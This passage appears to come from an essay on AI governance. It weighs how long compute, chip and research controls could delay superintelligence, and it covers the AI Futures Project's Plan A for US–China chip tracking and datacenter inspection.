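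They don't know whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. They would rather stop the research that makes such monitoring necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. The rules would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

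### How long could controls last?

Scholl expects controls like those on nuclear material to delay superintelligence by years or perhaps a couple of decades. He thinks that preventing it for centuries would probably require some way to screen what people compute on their laptops, and perhaps even what they think about. He doesn't rule out doing this acceptably, but thinks it is far from obvious that anyone can.

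A participant who disagreed with him thought that limits could last more than a hundred years without such measures. Laptops become able to train dangerous AI only if people keep improving chips and algorithms, and governments can stop both. In the projection, a laptop would never match Grok 4 if both stopped improving. If laptop chips stopped improving but algorithms didn't, it would take about 14 years at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one.

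Other participants thought a laptop was the wrong machine to worry about. One said that a system a hundred or a thousand times as powerful would still barely count as a datacenter, and expected such systems to train models better than today's frontier within 10 to 15 years. A million dollars buys about 33 H100s at $30,000 each, which provide about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If chips and methods keep improving at the same rates, a million-dollar cluster could match Grok 4 in five to nine years. The participant who favoured long-lasting limits answered that governments can track million-dollar purchases without watching everybody.

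The two sides also disagreed about the nuclear precedent. The participant who expected limits to last claimed that the International Atomic Energy Agency had heavily curtailed research into cheaper nuclear weapons, and that governments could do the same for algorithms. Another participant replied that scientists may freely study lasers that could one day make uranium enrichment cheap. His own doctoral adviser had published a book in the 1980s with a chapter on the subject, which suggested directions for future research and did not mention the danger. He thought authorities would probably intervene only if someone tried to build a working system.

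The first participant accepted this description and thought a similar rule would be enough for AI. Researchers could work on related subjects, but the authorities would visit anyone who published a way to double training efficiency. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would prevent dangerous progress for a long time, even if individuals kept working. This is plausible for current methods, which companies have improved with enormous budgets, but less plausible for a method that a few people could find through theory and small experiments.

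### Restricting chips that people own

If research continued, governments could try to control the machines instead. One proposal in the discussion would require AI chips costing more than $1,000 to run only programs that carry an approved digital signature. Phones and games consoles mostly work this way already. A critic answered that no law requires them to, and that people who dislike it can buy an unrestricted computer. A rule covering home machines would affect far more people than nuclear controls do.

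AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would track AI chips and inspect each other's datacenters. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Datacenters that only run models would have slow links between their chips, which would make training there very inefficient.

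Plan A mostly leaves home computers unregulated. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defence of the plan, cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, governments could limit and tax it, or require makers to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. According to the essay, production would double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

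That date looks too late if the doubling refers to computing power. Laptop chips that improve 30% a year become about ten times as fast in nine years, even if factories make no more laptops than before. Better training methods would also reduce the share of the world's computers needed to train a model to a given level.

Redesigning the chips would be difficult too. Graphics and AI both rely heavily on matrix multiplication, and an RTX 5090 already does it about a fifth as fast as an H100. Datacenter chips differ more clearly in their larger memory and much faster links to one another, so a rule might target those features. But that rule would do little against a method that trained well on a single chip. One specialist who had advised the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a mechanism that would block only dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and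 concluded that there probably isn't one.

Plan A could also shorten the period in which limits on clusters work, because it requires companies to publish their research. This is meant to let each country check what the others are doing and to help more companies reach the frontier, but people with small machines would get the best methods at the same time. To offset this, the plan would have most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms.

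A failed agreement might leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if countries kept building datacenters during the deal and the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps a hundred times as much compute and run about ten times as fast. Plan A would therefore make the new datacenters easy to destroy, so that after a collapse countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

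None of these arrangements would work well against a new kind of AI that needed little compute from the start. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not be robust to such an AI, which is another reason they want to restrict research. Byrnes expects this kind of breakthrough. He thinks that once researchers know how to build such an AI, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train superintelligence from scratch.
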